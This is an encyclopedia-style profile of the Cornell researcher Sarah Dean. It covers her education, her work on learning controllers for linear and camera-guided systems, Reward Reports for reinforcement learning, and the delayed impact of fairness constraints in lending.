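# Sarah Dean: career and research in machine learning and control

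## Education, postdoctoral work and appointment at Cornell

Sarah Dean is an assistant professor of computer science at Cornell University. Her work combines machine learning, in which software fits a model to data and uses it to make predictions, with control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering things that change over time, such as cars and aircraft. She studies what happens when somebody acts on a prediction and the action changes the data that come next.

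In her doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems* (2021), Dean asked how engineers can anticipate a learned system's behavior before they deploy it, and whether they can design it so that the outcome is good. She began a later workshop talk at ICML, a major machine learning conference, with the same concern that a deployed model can alter the population it makes predictions about. The talk was titled *User Dynamics in Machine Learning Systems*.

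### Four basic concepts

A recommender system is software that selects items for a user by predicting what that user will like, as a music app does when it chooses songs. If the app plays a jazz track that the listener enjoys, and the listener then likes jazz a little more, the listener's taste behaves as a dynamical system. This means that the next state of the system, here the listener's taste, depends on its present state and on the actions taken, here the songs played.

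The app picks each song using a rule based on what it can observe, such as skips and replays. That rule acts as a controller, which chooses actions from observations so that a system behaves as wanted. The company may want more hours of listening, while the listener may want something else. The jazz track also changes what the listener plays next week, and the app learns from those plays. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its later inputs.

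In the notation of control theory, $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the action and $w_t$ whatever else disturbs the system. The state then moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = f_t(x_t, u_t, w_t).$$

The controller usually observes $x_t$ only through a measurement $y_t = g_t(x_t, v_t)$, where $v_t$ is measurement noise. For the listener, $w_t$ might be a friend's suggestion and $v_t$ a song skipped by accident. Optimal control is the problem of choosing actions, given all earlier measurements and actions, to minimize a total cost. Control theory has good solutions for restricted versions of this problem when $f_t$ and $g_t$ are known. The control half of Dean's thesis covers cases in which some part of these functions is unknown and must be learned from data.

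Most machine learning methods come from a simpler setting, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples and is tested on more of the same kind. The usual goal there is good average accuracy, which is a weak guarantee in a feedback loop. A lane detector can be accurate on average and still misread the one image that causes a crash, and small errors can build up as the car drifts into positions that its training data did not cover. Accurate predictions can also lead to bad actions. A lender who uses an applicant's zip code may predict repayment better but end up redlining, or refusing credit to whole neighborhoods.

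The analogy between a listener and a car is limited, and Dean does not press it. Physics supplies a decent $f_t$ for a car, but nobody has an equation of comparable quality for a person's taste or finances. The relevant quantities are also hard to measure, and there is no agreed way to express human values as a cost function. In the half of her thesis about people, she therefore set optimal control aside and asked the more modest question of how a simple decision rule affects the people subject to it.

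### Degrees and posts

Dean earned a bachelor of science in engineering (BSE) in electrical engineering and mathematics from the University of Pennsylvania, as her 2021 speaker biographies state. The *Fellows Community* directory of AI2050, a research fellowship program, lists the degree more briefly as a "BS in ESE", using the initials of Penn's electrical and systems engineering department.

She then moved to the University of California, Berkeley, for a master's degree and a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer sciences. As a graduate student, she received a Berkeley Fellowship and a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation. She submitted her thesis in the summer of 2021.

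By then she had been on the academic job market for some months. She gave an online talk with the same title as her thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, at the University of Chicago on February 8, 2021, at the invitation of Rebecca Willett, and at New York University on March 8, where Joan Bruna was her host. Northeastern University listed her as a faculty candidate when she gave it there on March 26. The abstract, which appears in all three universities' announcements, connected her work through reachability, the question of whether a system can be brought to a given state. Dean used "safety" to mean that a robot provably never reaches certain states, such as a collision, and "discovery" to mean that users of a recommender system can reach a wide range of items.

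After Berkeley, Dean became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington. Jamie Morgenstern, a computer scientist there who studies the social impact of machine learning, lists Dean among her postdocs on her home page, *Jamie Morgenstern*. Two papers they co-wrote appeared in spring 2022. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) models listeners and readers whose tastes change with what they consume. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022), which appeared a month later, examines users who choose between competing services. Three of its five authors, Morgenstern, Lillian Ratliff and Maryam Fazel, were at Washington.

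Both papers list Dean's affiliation as Cornell. Her appointment there seems to date from January 2022. A faculty listing copied in November 2021 on the blog *scalable game design summer institute* (2021) describes her as "Starting January 2022". The blog is a poor source by itself, but a policy paper of February 2022 already describes her as an assistant professor at Cornell. If the January date is right, her postdoc at Washington lasted about half a year, which is short, though the collaborations continued after she left.

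### The doctorate as training

Benjamin Recht advised Dean and chaired her thesis committee, whose other members were Francesco Borrelli and Moritz Hardt. Her acknowledgments are unusually specific about who taught her what, but they are weak evidence of how good the supervision was, because students use acknowledgments to thank people rather than criticize them.

Dean arrived unsure where to focus. By her account, Recht showed her that she did not have to choose, through a broad research program that kept "a unified rigorous perspective". She remembers discussing topics with him that ranged from robust control (designing controllers that work even when the model of the system is somewhat wrong) to recommender systems and computational microscopy. Hardt introduced her to the study of fairness in machine learning and taught her to think critically, and with technical precision, about using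 learned models in social settings.

Borrelli contributed through joint meetings between Recht's group and the model predictive control (MPC) lab at Berkeley. In MPC, the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At the meetings, Borrelli pressed Dean to explain the purpose of her work relative to what control engineers already did. The question was pointed because she came from machine learning, and control theorists had studied several of her problems for decades.

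Nikolai Matni, who was not on the committee, joined Recht's group as a postdoc and taught its members System Level Synthesis, a controller-design framework that tracks how uncertainty about a system affects its behavior. Dean called it "literally fundamental" to much of her thesis and devoted the first chapter after the introduction to it. She also credits Murat Arcak, Andrew Packard and Claire Tomlin with rounding out her education in control.

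Dean thanks the staff of Canopy, a company that worked on recommendation, and in particular Brian Whitman and Sarah Rich, for introducing her to recommender systems in a real setting. The last chapter of her thesis is on recommendation, and she worked out its central idea with a fellow student, Mihaela Curmei.

The people she names as collaborators fall into fairly distinct groups:

| Line of work | Collaborators |
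|---|---|
| Learning controllers from data | Horia Mania, Nikolai Matni, Stephen Tu, Vickie Ye |
| Fairness and wellbeing in decisions such as lending | Lydia Liu, Esther Rolf, Max Simchowitz, with Joshua Blumenstock and Daniel Björkegren on welfare economics |
| Reachability in recommender systems | Mihaela Curmei |
| Nonlinear control | Andrew Taylor, Ryan Cosner, Aaron Ames, Yisong Yue and others |
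| Planning over a moving horizon, including autonomous racing | Ugo Rosolia |
| Racing from camera images, on real hardware | Aurelia Guy, Rohan Sinha, Vickie Ye |
| Optimization as one part of a larger system | Zack Phillips, Laura Waller |

The work in the first three rows became Dean's thesis. Of the other people listed in those rows, only Curmei also appears on the 2022 paper with the Washington group.

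### GEESE and Reward Reports

At Berkeley, Dean also co-founded Graduates for Engaged and Extended Scholarship in computing and Engineering (GEESE), a student group described in speaker biographies as transdisciplinary. She ran it with McKane Andrus, Roel Dobbe, Nitin Kohli, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and Tom Zick, and wrote in her thesis that their conversations changed how she thinks about technology.

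Four of these organizers later wrote *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021), which compared three research communities that all claim to serve the public: AI safety, fair machine learning, and the branch of robotics that designs machines to work around people. They argued that these names are misleading, since everyone agrees that a system should be safe and fair and should run without constant supervision. The communities differ in what they count as a well-posed problem. In their account, AI safety researchers want a system to treat human preferences as unknown quantities and learn them from behavior. Researchers in fair machine learning translate standards that institutions already use into mathematical form, and roboticists look for guaranteed control of a machine with humans nearby. The paper mainly provides terms for comparing the communities,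 rather than findings, but it helps to place Dean's own work. Half of her thesis is close to this branch of robotics, and the other half is close to fair machine learning.

In February 2022, the same four people made a practical proposal about reinforcement learning in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper for Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which software takes a series of actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts how it chooses actions to collect more reward in total. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) argued that the main risk in ordinary machine learning lies in a model's outputs, such as an unfair decision, while in reinforcement learning it lies in how the designers set up the task. The designers decide what earns reward, how far ahead the system plans and what information it may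 use. If a video app earns reward for minutes watched, it may learn to maximize minutes regardless of what its users came for.

Developers already had standard forms for describing a dataset ("datasheets") or a trained model ("model cards"). *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a longer treatment by Gilbert, Lambert, Dean, Zick and a new co-author, Aaron Snoswell, explained why a new model card after every update would not be enough. A model card describes a model at one moment, while the effects of a deployed system shift with use. It also leaves out why the designers chose a particular learning method and what evidence would change their minds. Finally, a model can change while its interface looks the same to users.

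Their alternative starts from three kinds of feedback, which a chatbot can illustrate. Control feedback occurs when the chatbot reads the conversation so far and produces the next words, while the model stays fixed. Behavior feedback occurs when the company collects users' ratings and retrains the model on them. Exogenous feedback occurs outside the product, when people search the web or write differently because chatbots exist, and the world no longer quite matches what the designers had in mind. The designers cannot plan for all of this in advance, so the document has to change along with the system.

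A Reward Report has six sections:

1. *System details*: who runs the system, and since when.
2. *Optimization intent*: what the system is meant to achieve, which measures count toward the reward, which ones the designers only monitor, and known ways of failing.
3. *Institutional interface*: whose interests the system touches, and whether people can contest its decisions.
4. *Implementation*: how the designers built the reward, where the data come from, and how often they retrain.
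5. *Evaluation*: tests before and after release, and how far the former predict the latter.
6. *System maintenance*: when the designers will revisit the report, which events force an earlier review, and a log of changes.

The log is the main novelty. In each entry, the designers record what they changed and which observations led them to change it, so a reader can check earlier expectations against later events.

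An argument in the white paper's appendix is close to Dean's own subject. Many recommenders choose items without modeling any effect on the user. Gilbert and colleagues saw an advantage in this, because an algorithm that does not account for its influence on people is not optimizing a long-term plan to manipulate them. But the influence still exists, and no one is tracking it. Gilbert and colleagues wanted designers to document why leaving it out of the model was acceptable and how they would monitor it.

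How well the proposal works depends on who fills in the form. For their main example, BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, Gilbert and colleagues had the cooperation of its designers. They asked, among other things, how often Meta would retrain the model and what output would make it take the chatbot offline, and an outsider could hardly answer either question. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, teaching material from the AI company Hugging Face, Lambert conceded that private companies run many of the most influential systems under little regulation, which leaves the public to document them. The white paper's solution was to make the reports part of outside oversight wherever safety is at stake, with regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups as the readers.

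Dean co-authored both papers, with Gilbert as first author. She is listed second of four authors on the white paper and third of five on the longer one. The language of states, dynamics and feedback may have come from her, since her thesis also uses it, but it could as easily have come from Lambert, who worked on learned models for robots too.

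## Doctoral research on learning to control physical systems

Dean wrote the control half of her thesis with machines such as cars and drones in mind. One chapter covers machines whose motion is partly unknown, and another covers machines that move predictably but rely on a camera whose images are hard to interpret. In both, Dean asked how much an engineer must learn before a controller can safely use the result.

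### Learning an unknown linear system

Dean began with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the problem of controlling a linear system at the lowest cost, where cost is quadratic in state and action. The system moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t.$$

The state $x_t$ is now a list of $n$ numbers, such as positions and speeds, the action $u_t$ is a list of $p$ numbers, and the disturbance is random noise. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own, and $B$ describes how actions change it. Each step adds a penalty of $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, where the engineer chooses $Q$ and $R$ to set how heavily to penalize deviations and effort. If $A$ and $B$ are known, a textbook formula gives the best controller, which has the form $u_t = K x_t$ for a fixed matrix $K$.

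In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2017), Dean, Mania and colleagues studied the case in which $A$ and $B$ are unknown. They chose this simple problem because researchers were testing learning methods on complicated robots without a baseline for what a given amount of data should achieve. When a robot performed badly, researchers had difficulty telling whether the cause was a weak algorithm or a software bug. The journal version appeared in *Foundations of Computational Mathematics* in 2020, and later work, such as *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025), cites it.

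Their method, Coarse-ID control ("ID" for identification), has three steps:

1. Apply random actions, record how the state responds, and find the matrices $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ that fit the records best by least squares.
2. Compute bounds $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ on how far $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ can be from the truth.
3. Design a controller that is stable for every system within those bounds.

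A one-dimensional example shows why the third step matters. Suppose the true system is $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t + w_t$, so that any deviation grows by 10 percent a step if nobody acts. An engineer estimates the coefficient as 1.0 and cancels it with $u_t = -1.0x_t$. The result is

$$x_{t+1} = (1.1 - 1.0)x_t + w_t = 0.1x_t + w_t.$$

A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to 0.1, then to 0.01, so the system is stable even though the estimate was wrong. With this controller, the remainder equals the estimation error, and deviations shrink to zero as long as the remainder is between −1 and 1. The engineer would lose control only if the estimate were off by at least 1, which means an estimate of 0.1 or below, or 2.1 or above.

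Other controllers tolerate much less error. If actions are expensive, the engineer might use $u_t = -0.2x_t$ and expect a remainder of 0.8. The true remainder is 0.9, and it would reach 1 if the true coefficient were 1.2, an error of only 0.2. The engineer therefore has to account for the uncertainty when choosing a controller.

For the second step, Dean and her co-authors proved how quickly the errors shrink. After $N$ separate experiments, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

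$$\|\hat B - B\| \le 16\cdot\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{n+2p}{N}\cdot\log\frac{36}{\delta}}\,,$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the typical sizes of the noise and of the random actions, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the most that a matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. Stronger excitation helps, and four times as many experiments halve the bound. The bound for $A$ has the same form, except that it also depends on how easily actions and noise move the system in its most sluggish direction. A system that barely responds to a push in some direction reveals little about how it behaves there.

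### System Level Synthesis

The third step is hard to carry out directly. After $k$ steps, the effect of a disturbance depends on $(A+BK)^k$, a complicated function of $K$, and a search over $K$ can get stuck at a poor answer. Dean used System Level Synthesis, the framework she had learned from Matni, to avoid this. The designer does not choose $K$ at first, but chooses how the state and the actions should respond to a disturbance 1, 2, 3 or more steps after it happens. If $\Phi_x(k)$ and $\Phi_u(k)$ are these responses, they only have to satisfy

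$$\Phi_x(1) = I, \qquad \Phi_x(k+1) = A\,\Phi_x(k) + B\,\Phi_u(k).$$

Because these conditions are linear, the problem becomes convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The chosen responses then determine the controller.

For Dean's purposes, the main advantage is that the framework shows what a wrong model does. Suppose the designer uses $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ in these conditions. The true system then behaves as if somebody had replaced the disturbance $w$ by $(I+\Delta)^{-1}w$, where

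$$\Delta = (\hat A - A)\Phi_x + (\hat B - B)\Phi_u.$$

If the size of $\Delta$ is below 1, the true system is stable. In the one-dimensional example, the size of $\Delta$ is 0.1, the same as the remainder. The designer cannot compute $\Delta$ without knowing $A$ and $B$, but can use $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ to keep its size below 1 in the worst case.

In her thesis, Dean states the price of this caution as follows:

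$$\frac{J - J_\star}{J_\star} \le 5\,\bigl(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B\|K_\star\|\bigr)\,\|\mathfrak{R}_\star\|_{\mathcal H_\infty}.$$

- $J$ is the cost of running the learned controller on the true system, measured as the square root of the long-run average cost.
- $J_\star$ is the lowest possible value of $J$, which an engineer who knew $A$ and $B$ would achieve.
- $K_\star$ is that engineer's controller, so $\|K_\star\|$ is large when good control takes strong actions.
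- $\|\mathfrak{R}_\star\|_{\mathcal H_\infty}$ is the most that the system under $K_\star$ can amplify a disturbance.

The bound holds when its right-hand side is at most 1. It means that the extra cost grows in proportion to the estimation error, and that systems sensitive even under perfect control are also harder to control from data.

### What the simulations found

Dean and her co-authors tested the method on a simulated system with three connected nodes. Each node's value grew by 1 percent a step and gained 1 percent of its neighbors' values. The objective penalized effort a thousand times as heavily as deviation, so the best controller acts weakly. In a one-dimensional system with a coefficient of 1.01 and the same penalties, the best controller multiplies the value by about 0.97 each step, so an error of little more than 0.03 could make the system unstable. They collected data in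 runs of six steps, with random actions as strong as the noise, and repeated the experiment 100 times.

After 60 runs, a naive controller, designed as if the estimate were exact, stabilized the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. The standard calculation gave the engineer no indication that it would fail in the other 20. With the robust design, the engineer can tell when the uncertainty is too large because the optimization has no solution. But when the naive controller was stable, it often performed better than the robust one.

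The researchers relaxed the robust design's objective by minimizing the cost on the estimated system instead of a bound on the worst-case cost, while keeping the stability requirement. The excess cost fell by nearly a factor of ten, but they had no performance guarantee for this version.

A second simulation added hard limits, requiring a point mass to keep its position and speed between −8 and 8 with a force between −4 and 4, even while the engineer was still learning how it moved. To learn within these limits, Dean added small random actions to those of a controller already robust to the initial uncertainty. The design problem behind her guarantee had no solution when model errors were 0.05 or more, but the result was close to optimal when they were 0.03 or less.

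The theoretical bounds are far too loose to use as engineering estimates. For the three-node system at 95 percent confidence, the theorem requires at least 119 experiments, more than the simulations used. With that many, it guarantees only that the error in $\hat B$ is below about 11, although the true $B$ has size 1. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take about 1.5 million experiments. The bounds are loose partly because the proof uses only the last step of each run. In practice, the researchers estimated the errors by bootstrapping, or refitting the model to simulated data to see how much the estimates vary. The bounds are more useful for showing which properties of a system make it hard to learn.

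The assumptions are also restrictive. The system has to be linear, the controller has to observe the whole state exactly, and the noise has to be independent from one step to the next. Most robots are nonlinear, and a disturbance such as a steady crosswind is not independent between steps. Dean suggested that for nonlinear systems it might be better to aim for stability and safety than for near-optimal performance.

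### Learning while operating

Coarse-ID control separates learning from operation, but a working machine incurs costs while it learns. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, a paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, measured this cost by regret:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t - J_\star\bigr),$$

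where $J_\star$ now stands for the best achievable average cost per step, without the square root. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average performance approaches the optimum.

Their algorithm runs in periods that double in length. In each period, it applies the current robust controller plus random exploration, then refits the model and redesigns the controller. Exploration with variance $T^{-\alpha}$ directly adds about $T^{1-\alpha}$ to the regret over $T$ steps. The model error is then about $T^{-(1-\alpha)/2}$, and since it adds regret at each step in proportion to its size, it contributes about $T^{(1+\alpha)/2}$ in total. The two contributions are equal at $\alpha = 1/3$, which gives regret of about $T^{2/3}$.

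No algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than about $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. An earlier approach had reached that rate by always acting on the most favorable model that the data allowed, but nobody knew how to solve the required optimization problem efficiently. Dean and her co-authors gave the first efficient algorithm with a high-probability guarantee that regret grows more slowly than $T$, though it needs a stabilizing controller to start from. Its regret bound grows as about $T^{2/3}$, so a thousand times as many steps raises the bound by a factor of about 100, compared with about 32 for $\sqrt T$.

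Three of the co-authors, Mania, Tu and Recht, soon showed that the caution was part of the problem. They proved in 2019 that with certainty equivalence, which means designing the controller as if the estimate were exactly right, the loss grows only as $\varepsilon^2$ when the estimation error $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The guarantee for the robust controller only limits the loss to something proportional to $\varepsilon$. In the one-dimensional example, the loss from certainty equivalence also grows roughly with the square of the error. With almost no penalty on actions, the estimate of 1.0, which is off by 0.1, raises $J$ by about 0.5 percent, and an error of 0.2 raises it by about 2 percent. The robust bound for an error of 0.1 allows an increase of 50 percent.

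The regret from model error over $T$ steps therefore becomes about $T^{\alpha}$, which equals the regret from exploration, $T^{1-\alpha}$, at $\alpha = 1/2$. The simpler method thus achieves $\sqrt T$ regret, the best possible rate. Dean accepts this in the thesis and concludes that robust design is most valuable when data are scarce and errors are still large. She also expects robust design to remain necessary when the system must respect hard limits, and leaves open whether $\sqrt T$ regret is achievable there.

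### Steering by camera

The next chapter reverses the problem, so that the engineer knows $A$ and $B$ but the controller receives only images. Dean learns a perception map, a function that estimates part of the state, such as position, from an image. The controller then uses the map's output as a sensor reading. This work appeared in two papers at L4DC, a conference on learning for dynamics and control: *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, with Matni, Recht and Ye, and *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, with Recht. ML Anthology lists them under 2020 and 2021, respectively.

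Like the lane detector, a perception map can have a low average error and still be unsafe. Dean constructed an example in which feedback makes this worse. A numerical version uses the same unstable system, $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t + w_t$, with a controller that cancels whatever position the map reports. Suppose the map is perfect between −1 and 1, except that it reports 0 when the true position is exactly 0.95, and that it always reports 0 outside that range, where it had no training data. Its average error over the training range is zero. But if a disturbance pushes the system to 0.95, the controller does nothing, and the state moves to 1.045. The map then reports 0 at every step, and the deviation grows by 10 percent each time. A guarantee therefore has to limit the error at every point the system may visit.

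Dean found two ways to get such a guarantee. The first is robust design. She assumed that the map is accurate near its training data and that its error grows by at most $S$ for each unit of distance from them. This leads to a circular problem, since the map is reliable only if the system stays near the training data, and the system stays there only if the map is reliable. Let $G$ be the most that a perception error of size 1 can move the state under the chosen controller. A deviation $d$ then causes an extra error of up to $Sd$, which causes a further deviation of up to $GSd$. If $GS < 1$, the effect dies out, and the total distance from the training data is at most

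$$\frac{d_0 + G\varepsilon}{1 - GS},$$

where $d_0$ is the distance the planned route already has from the data and $\varepsilon$ is the error at the training points. This distance must also stay within the range where the assumption about $S$ holds.

Dean acknowledges that robust control is "notoriously conservative", but she showed that in some systems the condition $G < 1/S$ cannot be weakened. For those systems, she constructed perception errors that make the controller unstable as soon as $G$ reaches $1/S$. The more practical difficulty is that the engineer has to assume $S$ or estimate it from extra data.

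The second way is to collect so much data that the map is accurate everywhere in the region of interest. Dean analyzed a simple map that compares a new image with stored ones and averages the positions recorded for those that look similar. During training, a cheap but noisy second sensor supplies the positions, and the engineer drives the system so that it covers the region evenly. Certainty equivalence is then safe, because the error is small throughout the region. However, this method needs a lot of data. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic term, the guaranteed bound on the loss shrinks as $T^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $T$ is the number of images and $d$ is the number of quantities the map estimates. Halving the bound takes 64 times as many images if the map estimates a position in the plane, and 128 times as many if it also estimates a heading.

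Dean tested both approaches in simulation, mostly with images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The images were realistic, but the vehicles moved by simple hovercraft physics. In the tests of robust design, one map was a neural network trained on about 30,000 dashboard images, and another matched visual landmarks against a database of about 200. Across 200 runs, the robust controllers stayed near the training data. Standard controllers, which ignored how perception errors grow, drifted away until perception failed.

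In the tests of dense data, a drone looked straight down from 40 meters. It had trained on 2,000 images taken while flying circles with radii of 35 to 45 meters. With the image-averaging map, it followed an ellipse with a half-width of 38 meters but lost control on one of 32 meters, which took it outside the training region. With the same method, a simulated car failed even on a route inside its training region, because the training images did not cover enough headings. The car succeeded with SLAM, a standard robotics method that updates its map of the surroundings as the vehicle moves, although the guarantee does not cover SLAM.

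### Safety with imperfect perception

Dean then worked on nonlinear systems with Recht and with Andrew Taylor, Ryan Cosner and Aaron Ames of the California Institute of Technology. In *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020) sought only to keep the system within a safe set of states and no longer tried to optimize its performance.

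A control barrier function $h(x)$ is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must choose an action $u$ for which

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The system may approach the edge, but ever more slowly. For a robot that sets its own speed, $h$ could be the distance to a wall in meters. With $\alpha(h)=h$, the robot may approach at 1 meter per second from a distance of 1 meter, and at 0.1 from a distance of 0.1. A computer can apply the rule as a filter on an existing controller, by picking the permitted action closest to the one the controller asked for.

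The rule assumes that the robot knows where it is. If it has only an estimate $\hat x$ with an error of at most $\epsilon$, the new rule requires

$$\dot h(\hat x,u) - \epsilon\,(a + b\|u\|) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat x)),$$

where $a$ and $b$ reflect how quickly the terms of the original rule change with position. If the robot's distance estimate may be off by 0.2 meters, it may approach at only 0.8 meters per second from an estimated distance of 1 meter, and it must stop at 0.2. The term with $\|u\|$ matters when the effect of an action depends on the state, since a strong action based on a wrong estimate can then do more harm. Dean and colleagues proved that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the rule keeps the true system safe. They also worked out how densely an engineer must sample training data in each part of the safe set for the rule to have a solution.

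They tested it on a simulated Segway that had to stay within a safe range of tilt. In one test, they shifted every tilt measurement by 0.2. In another, the Segway estimated its position and tilt from a fixed camera, using a model trained on 800 labeled images. In both tests, the Segway left the safe range with the ordinary filter but stayed within it with the new one. The largest error under the new filter in the camera test was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 it was designed for, so its success there depended slightly on spare margin.

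The proof assumes that the sensor has no random noise and that a single image determines the whole state. In practice, engineers often relax the rule slightly so that the computer always finds an action, which weakens the guarantee. The simulation did not show whether the method would work on hardware. In a 2021 follow-up, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, the method ran on a physical Segway with an onboard stereo camera and was more robust than the standard approach.

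The 2020 paper was a finalist for the best paper award at that year's Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), according to Synced (2020). The conference listed it under "Best Paper Award Nominees" on its page *Best System Paper Award Nominees*. The award went to a paper by Annie Xie and colleagues on robots that learn to influence other agents (CoRL, 2020).

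## Doctoral research on lending, fairness and recommendation

In the second half of her thesis, Dean turned from machines to people who apply for loans or choose what to watch. She set optimal control aside because people are hard to measure and predict, and their values are hard to write as an objective. YouTube, for example, was long known for recommending the most popular videos to everyone. After it began to optimize for predicted watch time instead of views, critics accused it of leading viewers toward extreme content. Dean saw little point in optimizing "a questionable objective subject to incorrect dynamical models", so she studied the effects of a single round of decisions.

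### When fair lending rules help or harm

In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), which won a best paper award at ICML, Liu, Dean and colleagues applied this approach to lending. Other researchers had proposed group fairness constraints, which require some statistic of a decision rule, such as its approval rate, to be equal across groups. These constraints were meant to protect disadvantaged groups, but there was often no rigorous argument that they did.

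In the model, a bank lends to two groups, of which group A is disadvantaged. An applicant with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$, which rises with the score. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues assumed that repayment adds 75 points to the score and default removes 150. A loan therefore changes the score on average by

$$\Delta = 75\rho - 150(1-\rho) = 225\rho - 150,$$

which is positive only if $\rho$ is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even where $\rho = 4(1-\rho)$, at 4/5. Applicants between 2/3 and 4/5 would gain from a loan that the bank does not want to make.

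People who get no loan keep their score. The average change in group $j$ is then

$$\Delta\mu_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau_j(x)$ is the fraction of those people who get a loan. Liu and colleagues compared three policies:

- *Maximum profit*: the bank lends to everyone above its break-even point.
- *Demographic parity*: the bank must lend to the same share of each group.
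- *Equal opportunity*: among the people who would repay, the bank must lend to the same share of each group.

Under either constraint, the bank still makes as much money as it can. It generally needs a different score threshold for each group, which courts might not allow.

A small invented population shows how the policies differ. The first two columns of numbers give people per 100 in each group, and the bank's gain is in units of the profit on one repaid loan.

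| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B | Bank's average gain per loan | Average score change per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 60 | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 20 | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | −3 | −105 |

Suppose group A makes up 12 percent of the population. To maximize profit, the bank lends to 20 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and the average score in group A rises by 10.5 points. Under demographic parity, it lends to 60 percent of each group, because group B is so much larger that bad loans in group A cost the bank less than giving up good ones in group B. A third of the loans in group A now go to people who will probably default, and the group's average score falls by 9 points. Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to 40 percent of group A and about 58 percent of group B, and group A's average score rises by 12 points.

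The result depends on the relative sizes of the groups. If group A made up between a seventh and a half of the population, bad loans to its members would cost the bank more in total. The bank would then maximize profit under demographic parity by lending to 40 percent of each group, and group A would gain 12 points under this constraint too.

Liu and colleagues proved that each constraint can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and that neither constraint is better in every setting. They called a fall in the average "active harm", and a worse result than maximizing profit would give "relative harm". Maximizing profit never causes active harm if the bank is more cautious than the borrower should be. In the example, the bank requires a repayment probability of 4/5, while the borrower should require only 2/3. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary bank, which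 can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. It would not hold for a lender that makes money on loans its customers are likely to regret.

Equal opportunity can also cause relative harm by making the bank lend too little. Suppose 30 percent of group A repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1, while 60 percent of group B repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.7. A bank that maximizes profit then lends to 79 percent of the people who would repay in group A but only 66 percent in group B. If group A is again 12 percent of the population, the most profitable way to equalize these shares is to cut the proportion of group A that receives loans from 30 to about 25 percent. Demographic parity cannot have this effect when the bank already lends to a smaller share of group A than of group B.

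The case for both constraints is stronger when the bank underestimates group A's scores. The bank then lends the group too little under every policy, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help.

### Tests on credit scores

Liu and colleagues ran the model on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and non-Hispanic white borrowers. They counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

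When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity led to so many loans that the average score of Black borrowers fell. Equal opportunity had about the same effect on their scores as maximizing profit, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times what a repayment earned, the bank needed a repayment probability above 10/11 to expect a profit, and none of the policies caused active harm. Fairness constraints may do more good in that case, because a bank acting in its own interest refuses many loans that would help borrowers. The Black share of the population is 18 percent in the paper and 12 percent in Dean's thesis, but both report the same pattern.

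The simulation uses real scores and default rates, but the 75-point gain and 150-point loss are assumptions, since the data cannot show how a particular loan changed anyone's score. The simulation is therefore evidence that a fairness rule could do harm in a realistic population, but not that any rule has done so.

### Looking more than one step ahead

The main objection to the model is that it covers only one round of lending. Liu and colleagues replied that designers usually know when they will next evaluate a system and perhaps redesign it, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the bank's choices.

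In the model, a borrower who repays with probability 0.9 gains 52.5 points on average, but one such borrower in ten loses 150. If the model is repeated for more rounds, borrowers whose loss takes them below the bank's threshold get no more loans. Their scores can't recover, because the model leaves the scores of rejected applicants unchanged. A group's average score could therefore rise in the first round while some of its members permanently lose access to credit.

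Dean cites a follow-up by D'Amour and colleagues that analyzed where the same model settles after many rounds. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes methods that estimate the delayed impact of a decision rule from later data and use the estimate as a reward when choosing the next rule. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues built a learning algorithm that lets the user limit the probability of returning a rule with an unfair long-term impact. These methods need data on what happened to people after the decisions, which lenders may not have for years.

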